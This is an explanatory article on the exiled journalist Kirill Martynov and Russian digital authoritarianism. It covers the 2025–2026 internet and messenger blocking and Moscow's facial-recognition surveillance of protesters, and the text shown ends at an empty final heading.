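# Kirill Martynov on digital authoritarianism, surveillance and facial recognition in Russia

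## Who Kirill Martynov is and what digital authoritarianism means

Kirill Martynov (born 1981) is a Russian philosopher and journalist. He edits Novaya Gazeta Europe, a newspaper that Russian journalists in exile publish from Riga, Latvia, and comments weekly on the Russian government's actions. That government blocks websites and messaging apps, runs cameras that can recognize faces in a crowd, and plans to use artificial intelligence to sift the data it holds on migrants. This is usually called digital authoritarianism, the use of digital technology by an unaccountable government to watch, censor and punish the people it rules.

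### From the lecture hall to an exile newsroom

Martynov graduated from Moscow State University, holds a doctorate in philosophy, and taught from 2007 to 2020 at the Higher School of Economics (HSE), a large state university in Moscow. He was already thinking about technology there. *Ethics 2.0*, HSE's write-up of a conference talk, describes him discussing the dangers of artificial intelligence and how people help robots understand what is good. He also complained that nobody had yet thought through how the mobile internet had changed the way people communicate.

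HSE dismissed Martynov in August 2020. The university cited a cut in the number of philosophy courses, while he blamed his political views. The conference biography *Kirill Martynov* gives "political reasons" as fact, but speakers usually supply their own biographies, so this adds little to his own account. Both explanations could be true, since a university can cut courses to remove a lecturer. He and other academics whom HSE had let go then founded the Free University, which teaches online.

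By that time he had a second career in journalism. According to the Wilson Center's short profile *Kirill Martynov*, he had been politics editor of the Moscow newspaper Novaya Gazeta since 2014 and a deputy to its editor-in-chief, Dmitry Muratov, since 2017. He left Russia in early 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and that April he and other journalists from the paper started Novaya Gazeta Europe.

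In 2023 the Russian state labelled both his exile newspaper and the Free University "undesirable". This status bans an organisation from working in Russia and makes it a crime to cooperate with it, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Court Jails Exiled Journalist Kirill Martynov 6 Years in Absentia* (2025). The Barents Observer's *Editor of Novaya Gazeta Europe sentenced in absentia to 6 years* confirms that the criminal case against him concerned both organisations. A Moscow court sentenced him in absentia to six years in April 2025; prosecutors had asked for seven, Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025) reported. The court also banned him from administering websites for three years, though it has no obvious way to enforce this in Riga. That November, Russia's financial monitoring agency added him to its register of "terrorists and extremists", according to Justice for Journalists' *Kirill Martynov*,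 an entry in a database of attacks on the press.

Martynov is himself a target of the state control he writes about. He knows parts of it first-hand and has good reason to think badly of the people who run it.

Martynov is still editor-in-chief of Novaya Gazeta Europe, according to the 2026 footer of its *About* page. Radio Svoboda, the Russian service of the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, also introduced him that way in September 2026, when he discussed the absurdity of Russian life with Voronin (2026) in *Курам на смех* ("A laughing stock").

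### Two newspapers with nearly the same name

Novaya Gazeta and Novaya Gazeta Europe are easy to confuse, and the distinction has mattered more since November 2026, when one of them ceased to exist.

Journalists founded Novaya Gazeta in Moscow in 1993, partly with money from Mikhail Gorbachev's Nobel Peace Prize. It became known for investigating corruption and the wars in Chechnya, and Muratov won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. *The quiet death of Novaya Gazeta* (Davies, 2026) recounts that when wartime censorship arrived the next year, the paper asked 4,460 of its paying members whether it should carry on under the new rules or suspend work, and about 94% wanted it to carry on. The staff who stayed in Moscow worked with the war largely off-limits, which lost them some admirers. Others left and set up the exile paper. The reference to a "closure" in April 2022 in Martynov's conference biography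 is misleading, because the Moscow newsroom kept working, in reduced form, for another four and a half years.

Novaya Gazeta closed on 9 November 2026. The paper had announced the closure on 30 October in a statement headed "They have killed us", blaming pressure from the security services. Meduza's *Novaya Gazeta closes after 33 years under state pressure* (2026) reports that on the last day Sergey Sokolov, the final editor-in-chief, led one more editorial meeting, and the staff took down the portraits of six murdered colleagues and walked out of their office of 29 years. "The newspaper no longer exists", Sokolov told them. The Kremlin called the closure "a normal process of turnover". Davies notes that the closure in Moscow did not affect Novaya Gazeta Europe, which is a separate publication.

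The paper's closure shows that technology is only part of how a government can silence journalists. The authorities had blocked its website, and near the end it lost the system through which readers sent donations. But they also arrested members of its staff, and an eviction was part of what finally closed the paper.

### How much of his work is about technology

Martynov presents his views in signed columns, interviews, lectures and "Terrible News", a programme in which he goes through the week's events every Saturday. Technology is a fairly small part of this work. In one edition, *Как блокируют Telegram, что с сыном Кадырова, почему мычит Центробанк*, he promises to explain how the state is blocking the messaging app Telegram, what is going on with the son of the Chechen leader Ramzan Kadyrov and why the Central Bank is mumbling. The title of another, *Когда деньги на войну кончаются,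 государство ищет их в самых пагубных человеческих страстях* (Martynov, 2026), translates as "When money for the war runs out, the state looks for it in people's most ruinous passions". Beside that edition, the newspaper's site lists other articles by Martynov on the war in Ukraine, Russia's designs on Europe and a political elite destroying itself.

Martynov wrote directly about digital control in a column of 4 April 2026. According to a summary by the American analyst Paul Goble, he argued that the Kremlin blocks the internet to break the ties people form without the state. Goble (2026), in *Putin's Efforts to Dismantle Internet Designed to Prevent Formation of Horizontal Ties*, presents this as a neglected point. Otherwise, Martynov is a political commentator who writes about technology when a political subject involves it. His newspaper covers technology far more widely than he does.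 As editor he is responsible for what it prints, but the findings are its reporters' own.

### What counts as digital authoritarianism

*Digital authoritarianism*, a systematic review by Roberts and Oosterom, found that much of the literature uses the term "digital authoritarianism" without clearly defining it, alongside competing terms such as "digital repression" and "networked authoritarianism".

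Scholars who define digital authoritarianism do so in different ways. Daucé, Loveluck and Musiani (2025), in *Digital Authoritarianism in the Making*, which came out of a five-year project on the Russian internet, define it by the type of regime, as authoritarian governments' use of information technology to monitor, oppress and manipulate societies. Gohdes, Koh and Schumann, in *Digital Authoritarianism*, define it by purpose. They include any practice aimed at manufacturing support for those in power, weakening existing opposition or preventing future opposition, which lets them look beyond classic dictatorships. G'sell, in *Digital Authoritarianism: from state control to algorithmic despotism*, lists information control, mass surveillance and a fragmented, isolated internet as the main pillars, and stresses that democratic governments can adopt such practices.

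The definition at the head of this section is narrower than most definitions of digital authoritarianism. It leaves out online propaganda, which Gohdes and colleagues include. It also requires a government that nobody can hold to account, and this is its main condition. Troitskiy argues for that condition in *On New Methods, Regulations, and Technologies for Surveillance of Foreign Citizens*, written for the Russian human rights organisation Memorial. Because every modern state watches people, he considers it more useful to ask what purpose surveillance serves, how the state carries it out, and whether anyone independent oversees it than to ask whether to permit it at all. A regime is authoritarian if its surveillance exists to keep the rulers in power, has no proper rules and faces no outside check, and it becomes digitally authoritarian when it relies heavily on digital tools for this surveillance.

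A definition of digital authoritarianism that exempts governments with good intentions or good institutions faces a serious objection. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Norway's government launched a contact-tracing app that Amnesty International condemned as highly invasive. There is no good reason to think Norwegian ministers wanted to crush dissent, but an app like that can still make people wary of going to a protest, and a worse government could inherit the equipment. The point about inheritance is strong. Still, a definition wide enough to cover both Norway's health officials and Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB), the main successor to the KGB, overlooks the fact that in Norway, Amnesty published its criticism and the government switched the app off.

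Digital authoritarianism includes both censorship, which controls what people can read or say, and surveillance, which gathers information about them. Either can exist without the other, since a state can block a website nationwide without knowing who used to read it, and a camera can film a street for years without silencing anyone. In a one-page outline of their chapter, Gohdes, Koh and Schumann (2025) list internet shutdowns and blocked accounts separately from targeted or mass surveillance. They also list deterrence through public awareness of surveillance, which connects the two because people who know the state is watching tend to censor themselves.

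Russia has long relied on that kind of fear. China built filtering into its internet from the outset, whereas the Russian state mostly left its own alone until the early 2010s, when protesters against election fraud used social media to organise. Daucé and colleagues describe the state's response as "low-tech and low-cost" at first. It passed vague laws, intimidated users and companies, and made internet providers and website hosts liable for content it wanted removed. This worked unevenly. Some providers ran two subnetworks, one with the surveillance box that the law required and one without. The fieldwork for the book ended in early 2022, though, and Daucé and colleagues describe a sharp tightening once the full-scale war began.

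Ordinary digital government is harder to distinguish from digital authoritarianism, because the two can look identical to the user. A state that lets people renew a passport or pay a tax online has to hold data on them, and most people are glad to skip the queue. Russia's "digital profile" for foreign citizens, which came fully into operation on 30 June 2026, also looks like a convenient administrative service. Torocheshnikova (2026), in *Тест на мигрантах. ФСБ запускает тотальный цифровой надзор* ("A test on migrants: the FSB launches total digital surveillance"), reports that Memorial disagrees. Memorial sees the profile as part of a larger infrastructure with which the state can collect personal data on a huge scale, match it up and use it to manage people, and it sees migrants as the pilot group for methods of control. To judge which description is right, one has to know who else can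 open the file, what they may do with it, and whether the person in it can get a mistake corrected.

### One camera, two uses

Suppose a camera above a metro turnstile is connected to facial recognition software, which turns a face into a list of numbers and compares it with stored faces. After a man robs a shop, an investigator opens a case and adds his picture to the watch list, the set of faces the system looks for. Two days later he walks through the turnstile, the software finds a close enough match, and the police get an alert. If they stop the wrong man, he can ask what the charge is and call a lawyer, and in a country with working courts a judge can release him.

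Now an officer adds the face of a woman who went to a demonstration to the list. The camera and software are the same, but the government has chosen her as a target because it finds her inconvenient. She isn't accused of a robbery that she could disprove, and she can complain only to people who answer to the government that put her on the list.

The Christian Science Monitor's *'The Digital Gulag'* reported an example of this second use in 2023. The journalist and activist Yekaterina Maksimova said that police had detained her five times in a year because of cameras in the Moscow metro. Officers would tell her that the cameras had "reacted" to her, often did not seem to know why, and let her go after a few hours. She had been arrested twice before, once after a demonstration and once over environmental activism, and supposed that she was in some kind of database. She stopped taking the metro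 when she had to be on time. This is one person's account, but it suggests that detentions like these are hard to dispute, because even the officers may not know the reason for them.

To find a robber, a camera system has to check everyone who passes, so it can already be used to find a protester too. Troitskiy distinguishes general surveillance, which covers everybody or some large group, from targeted surveillance of particular people, and points out that the same video systems can do both. He writes that since the late 2010s the Russian authorities have used their surveillance apparatus against opponents, journalists and activists as well as crime suspects. Extending surveillance in this way requires no new cameras, so counting cameras is a poor way to tell whether a city is repressive or just policed.

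### Whose words these are

"Digital authoritarianism" is mostly an academic term. Journalists often prefer "digital gulag", after the Soviet system of labour camps. The Christian Science Monitor used it in a 2023 headline, and the investigative reporter Andrey Zakharov used it in the subtitle of his book on Russian surveillance. The phrase is vivid but slightly inaccurate, because a camp holds people by force, while Zakharov argues in Veridica's *The Surveillance State* that the Russian system relies above all on fear. He also argues that the system has a weakness built into its design.

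Neither expression seems to be Martynov's. Goble does not attribute either to him, and the words he quotes from the April column, about the Kremlin wanting to "strip people of the sense that they are not alone", do not mention technology.

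## Martynov's argument that blocking the internet isolates people

Martynov's column appeared in Novaya Gazeta Europe on 4 April 2026, the week Russia was due to block Telegram completely. Its Russian title translates as "The destruction of the internet is an attempt to take away people's sense that they are not alone". This account is based on Goble's three-paragraph English summary, which quotes Martynov directly only once.

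Martynov thinks isolating people is a far more important motive for blocking the internet than keeping them from the news, which is what critics usually object to. People go online to find others who share their views, as well as to read. The groups they form are horizontal ties, links between people that the state does not organise. A ruler who wants a divided society, where each person faces the state alone, has reason to break these ties, and blocking the internet does so.

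Suppose a woman in Omsk thinks the war is a mistake. A banned website can tell her how many soldiers have died, but not whether her neighbours agree with her, which may matter more to her when she decides whether to sign a petition. She might learn that from a chat for her building, set up because of a broken lift. Bakulin (2026), a political analyst who writes under a pseudonym, describes the opposite process, in which people censor themselves, propaganda fills the gap, and each person with doubts concludes that few others share them.

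Martynov claims both that the Kremlin blocks the internet to isolate people and that blocking does isolate them. Either claim could be true without the other. The Kremlin might want to isolate citizens but instead anger them and lead them all to install the same VPN (a virtual private network, which gets round blocks by routing traffic through another computer). Or it might block the internet only to stop drones, and isolate people unintentionally.

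Other observers drew the same conclusion about the Kremlin's motive that spring. *Russia accelerates internet shutdowns* (2026), from the Warsaw research institute OSW, called the security reasons largely a pretext for cutting Russians off from independent information and "horizontal communication". Chatham House's *Moscow internet blackouts* (2026) said much the same. Alexander Isavnin, an IT specialist who had tried to organise a legal rally, told NBC News that "Putin really wants every Russian citizen to feel alone and rejected" (quoted in IBTimes UK's *Vladimir Putin Lambasted*). Their agreement is weak evidence because they were all inferring the Kremlin's motive from outside.

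### How Russia blocks the internet

In 2018 Russia tried to block Telegram by giving internet providers a list of addresses they had to block. Telegram kept changing addresses, so Roskomnadzor, the state communications regulator that orders websites and apps blocked, blacklisted millions of addresses belonging to cloud companies such as Amazon before giving up, according to Mediazona's *Russia's internet censorship in 2026* (2026).

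A 2019 law gave Roskomnadzor a better tool, a box on every provider's network that only the agency can operate. The law is the basis of the "sovereign internet", the programme to bring the country's internet under central state control. The box uses deep packet inspection to recognise the kind of traffic passing through as well as its destination. It can identify WhatsApp traffic by its pattern even when nobody can read the messages. Roskomnadzor can stop that traffic or slow it by any percentage, so that the app seems broken rather than banned. The boxes cannot always handle the volume of traffic, so blocked sites sometimes open. The government plans to raise their capacity two and a half times by 2030.

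Mobile shutdowns are cruder, because operators switch off mobile internet in an area. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Going dark* (2025) reports that the first widespread outages came in early May 2025, around Moscow's Victory Day parade, and that they had reached almost every region by July. The research group ExtremeScan (2026) puts Russia's total for 2025 at around 37,000 hours, the most of any country.

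During a shutdown, phones can still open a "whitelist" of approved sites. The first version, in September 2025, had 57 sites, including a state news agency, the government services portal, large banks and online shops. According to Mediazona, banks that refused to install interception equipment for the FSB lost their place on the list. The Moscow Times' Russian service reported that in August 2026 the digital ministry told hosting companies to move the permitted sites into separate blocks of addresses, a scheme the FSB had already approved. The stated aim was to fight VPNs and banned content, but the change would presumably also make it easier to keep the approved sites running while cutting off the rest.

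The whitelist includes MAX, a state-backed messaging app that the government promotes as a replacement for WhatsApp and Telegram. A law of December 2025 requires managers of apartment buildings outside Moscow to contact residents through MAX, and in July 2026 the big mobile carriers stopped charging for the data it uses, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Mobile Carriers Waive Data Fees for State-Backed Max Messenger* (2026). Neighbours can therefore keep messaging each other on MAX, but the FSB can read their chats because the app complies fully with surveillance laws that require apps to give users' correspondence to the security services, as CPJ's *Russian independent journalists fear MAX app, new online restrictions will hinder reporting* (2026) explains.

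### From blocked calls to a blocked encyclopedia

Roskomnadzor blocked voice calls on WhatsApp and Telegram in August 2025, citing phone fraud. By October it was restricting both apps fully in southern regions, and by late November it was slowing WhatsApp across the country. A total block on WhatsApp followed in February 2026, according to Hollowell's opinion piece *Independence Day* in Novaya Gazeta Europe.

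Telegram was harder to give up. It had almost 96 million users in Russia and served as a social network and news outlet as well as a messenger, according to Carnegie Politika (2026). On 10 February, Roskomnadzor announced tighter restrictions. In March, the head of the telecoms company Rostelecom called WhatsApp "dead" and said Telegram was "dying right now", according to bne IntelliNews' *Telegram traffic dying in Russia as Rostelecom reports WhatsApp already dead*. The full block was due on 1 April.

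Central Moscow lost mobile internet around 5 March, and the outage lasted nearly three weeks. Residents bought pagers and paper maps, and the newspaper Kommersant estimated that the first five days cost businesses 3 to 5 billion rubles. At the end of March, the digital minister told more than twenty large internet companies to block anyone using a VPN by 15 April.

Goble's summary ends with a forecast, possibly his own, that Putin would keep attacking the internet even if he had to retreat in places. The forecast has held up so far. The Moscow Times' *«Заблокирована». «Википедия» перестала открываться в России без VPN* (2026) ("'Blocked': Wikipedia stops opening in Russia without a VPN") reports that Wikipedia stopped opening without a VPN on 28 August. *Map shows scale of Russia's growing internet crackdown* (Pedler, 2026) reports 80 disruptions in 36 regions between 15 September and 20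 October, and a new pattern in which several regions or operators lose service at once. The count comes from a VPN provider, which has a commercial interest in the subject. A draft national AI plan proposes using AI to make VPN blocking 95% effective, according to The Moscow Times' *Власти задумали массово блокировать VPN у россиян с помощью искусственного интеллекта* (2026) ("The authorities plan to block Russians' VPNs en masse with AI"). Meduza's *Moscow court fines blogger 30,000 rubles for joke* (2026) reports that in October a court fined a blogger that amount for a joke presenting the 2020 lifting of the Telegram ban as current news.

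### Is isolation the purpose?

Officials say they shut down mobile internet because Ukrainian drones use mobile networks. *The Paradox of Russia's Internet Shutdowns* (Asmolov, 2026) accepts that the threat may be real. But shutdowns have hit Omsk and Tyumen, far from any front line, while drones still get through in the south, where outages are common. Blocking Telegram even stopped people in targeted regions from getting live warnings of attacks. The drone threat also doesn't explain why the state blocks Wikipedia, or WhatsApp on home connections.

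The strongest evidence against the official reason is a change parliament made in February 2026 to a bill on the FSB's power to have mobile networks shut down. Between readings, deputies replaced "requests" with "demands" and deleted the condition that there be a security threat. If drones were the only concern, keeping the condition would not have hindered the FSB.

This still does not prove that the Kremlin wants people to be lonely. In *Who Is Responsible for the Demise of the Russian Internet?*, Kolomychenko (2026) attributes the demise to a change inside the FSB. Until mid-2025 its technical departments oversaw the internet, and they tried to satisfy the Kremlin without paralysing the industry. Oversight then passed to the Second Service, which inherited from the KGB the job of persecuting dissidents. Kolomychenko traces the change to the March 2024 attack on the Crocus City concert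 hall, which killed 151 people and humiliated the service. According to later reports, the attackers had planned it on Telegram. She thinks the head of the Second Service then probably met Putin and offered to bring the internet under control, but this meeting is conjecture.

Other accounts also describe the FSB as being in charge. Stanovaya (2026), in *Is Opposition to Online Restrictions an Inflection Point for the Russian Regime?*, argues that the FSB pushed the restrictions through against the wishes of economic officials, big companies and the Kremlin's own political managers, while Putin approved measures he barely understood. Prokopenko and Kolyandr (2026), in *Internet crackdown shows Russian system crumbling from within*, add that the people who decide on the restrictions are not the people who are harmed by them. In The Irish Times (2026), the lawyer Sarkis Darbinyan says that the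 FSB has in effect been given the main switch for the Russian internet.

If they are right, Putin has less of a plan than Martynov thinks. But another part of the government may still want to isolate people. A security service that looks for internal enemies will distrust any group it did not approve, whether the members are planning a bombing or a petition, and it can break up such groups without a theory of the divided society.

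Hollowell offers a financial motive for the blocking. The son of Sergey Kiriyenko, the Kremlin's deputy chief of staff, runs VK, the company behind MAX, and MAX gains users whenever a rival is blocked. This motive explains the promotion of MAX well but hardly explains the mobile shutdowns. Hollowell thinks the security services were probably behind the campaign against Telegram. He also reports that Kiriyenko favoured banning Telegram, whereas Stanovaya describes Kiriyenko's team as irritated by the crackdown.

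Sukhov, a reporter at the Kyiv Independent, quotes an interviewee named Iuldashev, who suggests that Putin became afraid after Israeli intelligence used Iran's networks to locate and kill Ayatollah Khamenei. Iuldashev also suggests that Iran's near-total blackouts, with a whitelist for loyal channels, gave Moscow a model. There is little evidence for either theory so far.

Asmolov's explanation is the broadest. He argues that the state has moved from censoring particular platforms to controlling the infrastructure. It used to block only what it had banned, but a whitelist blocks everything it hasn't approved. Shutdowns let the authorities test whether they can suspend access, and they get people used to access being conditional. This system damages horizontal ties, but it also disrupts taxis and card payments, which a government that only wanted to isolate dissidents would have no reason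 to disrupt.

He contrasts the long Moscow outage with one in 2019, when the authorities cut the internet for a few hours during protests. The 2019 outage closely fits Martynov's claim about purpose, because it disconnected the protesters. In March 2026 there was no comparable protest to break up. The claim is therefore most convincing for the blocking of messengers, where the state blocks private conversation and pushes people towards an app it can read, and least convincing for the mobile shutdowns.

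### Does blocking isolate people?

If blocking breaks ties, people should be using the blocked messengers less. Three sources have relevant figures. www1.ru's *Russians spend less time online* (2026) gives daily reach, and Meduza's *Foreign messaging app audience in Russia grew* (2026) gives monthly audience figures from the measurement company Mediascope. CNews' *Впервые с начала блокировок число российских пользователей WhatsApp\* рвануло вверх* (2026) ("For the first time since the blocking began, the number of Russian WhatsApp users has shot up") gives the firm Digital Budget's count of monthly Android users.

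| Measure | WhatsApp | Telegram | MAX | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily reach, May 2026 (change since January) | 25.6m (−43%) | 40.2m (−49.3%) | 68.6m (+36.6%) | www1.ru |
| Monthly audience, June 2026 | 63.5m | 75.7m | 86.2m | Meduza |
| Monthly Android users, September 2026 (change in a year) | 57.9m (−30%) | 114m (+26%) | not given | CNews |

WhatsApp clearly lost users but still had 63.5 million a month in June. The figures for Telegram conflict. The state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta reports that Telegram's monthly audience fell from 90.8 million to 75.7 million in a year, while Digital Budget starts from almost the same number and reports a rise to 114 million. The difference in dates is too small to explain the gap, so it is unclear how many people Telegram lost, or whether it lost any.

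The fall in Telegram's daily use is more informative than the fall in its monthly audience. According to Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the monthly audience shrank by 17%, but the share of people who open the app on a given day fell by nearly half, from 55.3% to 28.7%. Most users apparently kept the app but opened it less often, so blocking seems to have weakened their ties to one another without cutting them. However, these figures only count people who open the app, and do not show whether they talked to strangers who shared their views.

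Russians disagree about what such figures mean. Eldar Murtazin, a telecoms analyst, called the blocking doomed in Говорит Москва's *IT‑эксперт назвал блокировки в интернете «обречёнными на провал»* (2026) ("IT expert calls internet blocking 'doomed to fail'"), citing the number of people who still visit YouTube. A month earlier, the same radio station reported a parliamentary deputy's claim that Telegram's traffic was falling steadily despite VPNs and that 90 million people used MAX every day.

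People also talk to each other on MAX, which complicates the idea that blocking the internet isolates them. By March 2026 it had 25.5 million group chats, according to VK's *MAX messenger tops 100 mn registered users* (2026), though that figure doesn't show how freely people speak there. Some users, including government officials, keep a cheap second phone just for MAX, which the press freedom group IPI says people call a "maxophone". An exiled journalist told CPJ that her mother in Russia was afraid to install the app because of her daughter's work, which left the family to choose between being watched and being harder to reach.

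VPNs let many people avoid this choice. Bakulin cites polling in which the share of Russians who use one rose from 25% in March 2024 to 36%. But he describes knowing how to use a VPN as a privilege of the young, the educated and the better off, so blocking may separate people from their relatives more than from friends who share their politics. A man in Vologda region told Newsweek that he had to change the name of his Wi-Fi network to communicate with his mother. A reader in Yekaterinburg told Meduza (2026) that his phone and computer now felt like aeroplanes with enormous instrument panels.

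Blocking Telegram also weakened the state's ties to its own audience. OSW's *Russia blocks Telegram and cracks down VPNs* (2026) reports that in the second half of March, pro-government channels on Telegram lost about 40% of their views and opposition channels only 17%, because the opposition's readers were more likely to have VPNs. This complicates Martynov's argument, because at least in those weeks, blocking did less harm to the audiences that the Kremlin had most reason to break up.

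Bakulin goes further and argues that censorship works against the rulers. Officials hide their mistakes, so an autocrat needs somewhere to hear people complain, but people complain honestly only on a platform they trust, and few trust MAX. He also cites research on Syria and Egypt, where blocking led people to discuss politics offline more often, which strengthened the bonds that made mass protest possible. He says this happens only when people believe the government is censoring for its own benefit and still want what it has blocked. He thinks Russians meet both conditions, since 55% do not support the campaign against Telegram and WhatsApp. But he does not expect the regime to fall soon, and protesting in Russia is far riskier than it was in many of the countries he discusses.

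Andrey Kolesnikov, a columnist for several Russian publications, agrees with Martynov about the purpose of blocking the internet. He writes in *In Free Fall* (Kolesnikov, 2026), published two days after Martynov's column, that the state is trying to deprive people of "social connectivity". But he is more hopeful about the effect. In a March column, which Goble (2026) summarises in *Putin's Moves against the Internet Showing Russians He Wants to Repress Everyone*, he argued that most Russians had assumed repression was a problem for liberals and troublemakers, and that losing the internet is teaching them that it concerns everybody.

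Opinion data partly fit this. Asmolov cites an index in which internet regulation is the leading cause of anxiety among Russians, scoring about five times as high as drone attacks. The state pollster VTsIOM recorded a drop of 7.3 percentage points in Putin's rating over three months that spring, though he had other problems at the time. But a shared grievance does not by itself connect people, because millions can be angry about their own phones without learning that their neighbours are too. Martynov thinks the Kremlin wants to prevent them from finding out.

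A youth movement called Scarlet Swan tried to turn the grievance into a protest, planning rallies in Moscow and St Petersburg for 29 March 2026. Iurshina writes in *No Connection in the Land of Despair* that as the call spread online, profiles that were probably fake appeared beside the genuine ones, and people began to suspect a trap. The authorities then banned the rallies, citing COVID-19. Small groups and lone protesters came out anyway in several cities.

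These protests show that strangers could still find one another and agree on a date during the worst of the restrictions. Their small size is weak evidence of isolation, because the ban and the fear of arrest would also have kept people at home. The fake profiles, whoever made them, may be better evidence for Martynov's worry, because they made people who were still connected afraid to trust each other.

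## Facial recognition and the loss of anonymity in Moscow

Martynov does not seem to have published an argument about facial recognition, pandemic tracking or the state's collection of personal data, though he may have mentioned them in his weekly broadcasts. Two of his colleagues at Novaya Gazeta investigated Moscow's cameras in 2019, when he was the newspaper's politics editor.

People who can't find each other online can still meet in a square, and until recently most of them were anonymous there. Police could see their faces but usually didn't know their names. Facial recognition lets police identify them, sometimes days after the gathering and sometimes before they reach the square.

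### From the ticket gate to the police room

*Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent*, a March 2023 Reuters investigation by Masri, describes the case of Andrey Chernyshov, a 51-year-old bank employee. In spring 2022 he stood alone by a fountain in central Moscow with a home-made poster that said "Peace to Ukraine". A little over a week later he entered a metro station on his way to an anti-war protest, and police stopped him and told him he was on a wanted list.

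The camera at the gate had photographed him, as it photographs every passenger. Software turned his face into a list of numbers, called a template, which is much the same for two pictures of one person even if the light or angle differs. An IT director at the metro described the template to the state news site Vesti.ru in August 2026 as one "long, long vector". He was talking about the system that lets passengers pay by face, but police matching uses the same principle.

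The software next compared Chernyshov's template with those on the watch list. It scores each comparison from 0 to 100%, and someone has to decide what score sets off an alert. A lower threshold catches more of the people on the list but also flags more strangers. A lawyer at Roskomsvoboda, a Russian digital rights group, says in OVD-Info's *How the Russian state uses cameras against protesters* (2022) that no rule sets the score police need before they can act. In case files, OVD-Info, which monitors political arrests, found one score of 78% and another of 77.87% for an activist in a medical mask. These scores measure how closely two faces resemble each other, not the probability that the police have the right person, which also depends on how many other faces the software searched.

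Finally, the alert went to officers at the station. The 29 people Masri interviewed about such stops said police came within seconds or minutes. Officers held Chernyshov for a few hours, released him without charge and detained him again on his way home. A man from the Centre for Combating Extremism, a police department that deals with political activists, advised him to stay away from demonstrations because he had a young child.

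The system apparently also keeps records of people's journeys. Police stopped Sergei Pinchuk, a courier, in the metro that May. He said their handheld device showed about ten photos of him, all seemingly taken by metro cameras on different dates.

### How a face gets a name

Police need a photo of each person on a watch list, and the state already has one of almost every adult in their passport file. In the case files that OVD-Info examined, police had compared protesters' faces with photos from passports and residents' social benefit cards. For one Moscow city deputy, they used the photo from a passport that was no longer valid. Other police databases hold addresses and past prosecutions, so a single match can lead police to a person's name, address and record.

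Police also photograph people they detain at protests, often illegally, but OVD-Info's figures suggest that these pictures are a minor source for the system. OVD-Info heard from 164 people whom police had pursued over a rally in April 2021. Only 37 of them had been detained at an earlier protest, and police had photographed 16 of those at the station. Another source is the biometric data that the state collects from foreigners when they apply to enter the country, according to Troitskiy.

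Naming an unknown protester is harder than spotting a listed passenger, because the software has to search a huge database instead of a short list. If it confuses one pair of strangers in a million, a search through ten million passport photos would turn up about ten wrong people. Anton Maltsev, a computer vision specialist, told OVD-Info that police could use phone records to limit the search to the tens of thousands of people who had been near the protest. At the same error rate, that search would usually turn up no wrong people. Phone data would therefore make cameras much more useful to the police, though Maltsev was describing what is possible rather than documented practice.

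Moscow's Department of Information Technologies runs the city's central video store. The Moscow City Court has held that the store contains no names or biometric data and that the department does not identify anyone. But an officer from the Centre for Combating Extremism testified that the department had sent his unit footage of the April 2021 rally together with a list of potential protesters. His testimony is hard to reconcile with the court's ruling.

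### What Novaya Gazeta reported in 2019

Moscow connected about 3,000 cameras to facial recognition in September 2017. During the 2018 football World Cup, police used some 500 cameras in several cities to detain about 180 people. In autumn 2019, Dariya Kozlova and Arnold Khachaturov of Novaya Gazeta investigated the much larger network that followed. The Ukrainian outlet Hromadske published an English adaptation of their reporting, *Moscow Launches China-Inspired Surveillance System*.

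By 2019, Moscow had reportedly installed or updated 162,000 of a planned 200,000 cameras. But the city had already claimed 160,000 cameras in 2017, when it had connected only about 3,000 of them to facial recognition, so the 2019 total may include many without this capability.

Their most revealing source worked in the Presidential Administration. After a summer of protests in Moscow, this person said that force "works poorly and looks even worse". The alternative was to link facial recognition to people's social media profiles and government services accounts, and send them fines directly. Riot police would not be needed, and anyone thinking of going to a rally would have to consider how much it would cost. The political appeal is that fining a student doesn't make news around the world the way a student's bloody face does.

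Peter Ivanov, a sociologist, told the newspaper that Russia lacked the coordination to copy China's system of mass surveillance. He expected facial recognition to become "a dangerous toy for the security services" instead. If officers knew someone was an activist, he said, they could detain that person in advance for walking towards a building with something that looked like a poster.

The Moscow Times (2019) reported that police stopped a man named Mikhail Aksel at Sportivnaya metro station. His profile in their system listed no case number, investigating officer or charges, only that someone at the Centre for Combating Extremism had added him. The policeman explained that an ordinary administrative arrest would appear in grey, while Aksel's details were in red with a warning. The police let him go after a hurried phone call.

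### From lockdown to protest

The pandemic gave the authorities a reason to track nearly everyone. Meduza's *Surveillance pandemic* (2020) summarises a report by the human rights group Agora, which found that the authorities had tracked people's movements across the country through mobile phone data. In Moscow, patients had to install an app called Social Monitoring. For *As Russia Lifts Lockdowns, Expanded Surveillance Network May Remain*, Luxmoore spoke to an infected mother of seven who was required by the app to take a selfie every two hours, day and night, to prove she was at home.

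Cameras also helped enforce these rules. Moscow police have a tool called PARSIV, which searches video archives for a particular face. OVD-Info found mentions of it in 2020 court rulings on breaches of health rules and in cases against protesters.

On 21 April 2021, thousands of people rallied in Moscow for the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The police made few arrests and seemed to have decided not to interfere. But over the next week they detained more than a hundred people. Artem Pugachev, a student, woke up to officers at the door of his dormitory room. In court he watched a video of a crowd walking down a street, which froze when he turned his face to the camera. The court sentenced him to ten days.

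Half of the Kremlin source's idea had come true: riot police kept back, but nobody sent out automatic fines. Instead, officers went from door to door, waited on station platforms, and got a university dean to call in a student who had refused to come to the police station. This took a lot of work, and the courts received more than 180 cases in that first week, equal to about 3% of the roughly six thousand people officials counted at the rally. But people who had got home safely could no longer assume the police would leave them alone, as police detained one Muscovite in September over a rally in January.

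After the invasion of Ukraine, police turned to preventive detention, holding people before a protest to keep them from taking part. Masri and her colleagues reviewed more than 2,000 court cases and found that cameras had played an important role in the arrests of hundreds of protesters, mostly in 2021. The court records contained less information about preventive detention, because people who are never charged don't end up in court, so Reuters interviewed 29 people whom police had stopped in the Moscow metro.

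All but one of the detainees said they understood from officers that facial recognition had flagged them. At least 14 heard the name Sfera ("Sphere"), the metro's video analysis system. One man was on his way to the theatre with his wife and children, and a woman was taking her mother to the doctor, when they were stopped. At least 12 had to sign a paper before they could leave, either promising not to protest or acknowledging a warning. None was charged. On Victory Day in 2022, an officer told the architect Luba Krutenko that a protest was planned in the city centre and that the police had a list of people to keep away from it.

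### How many people?

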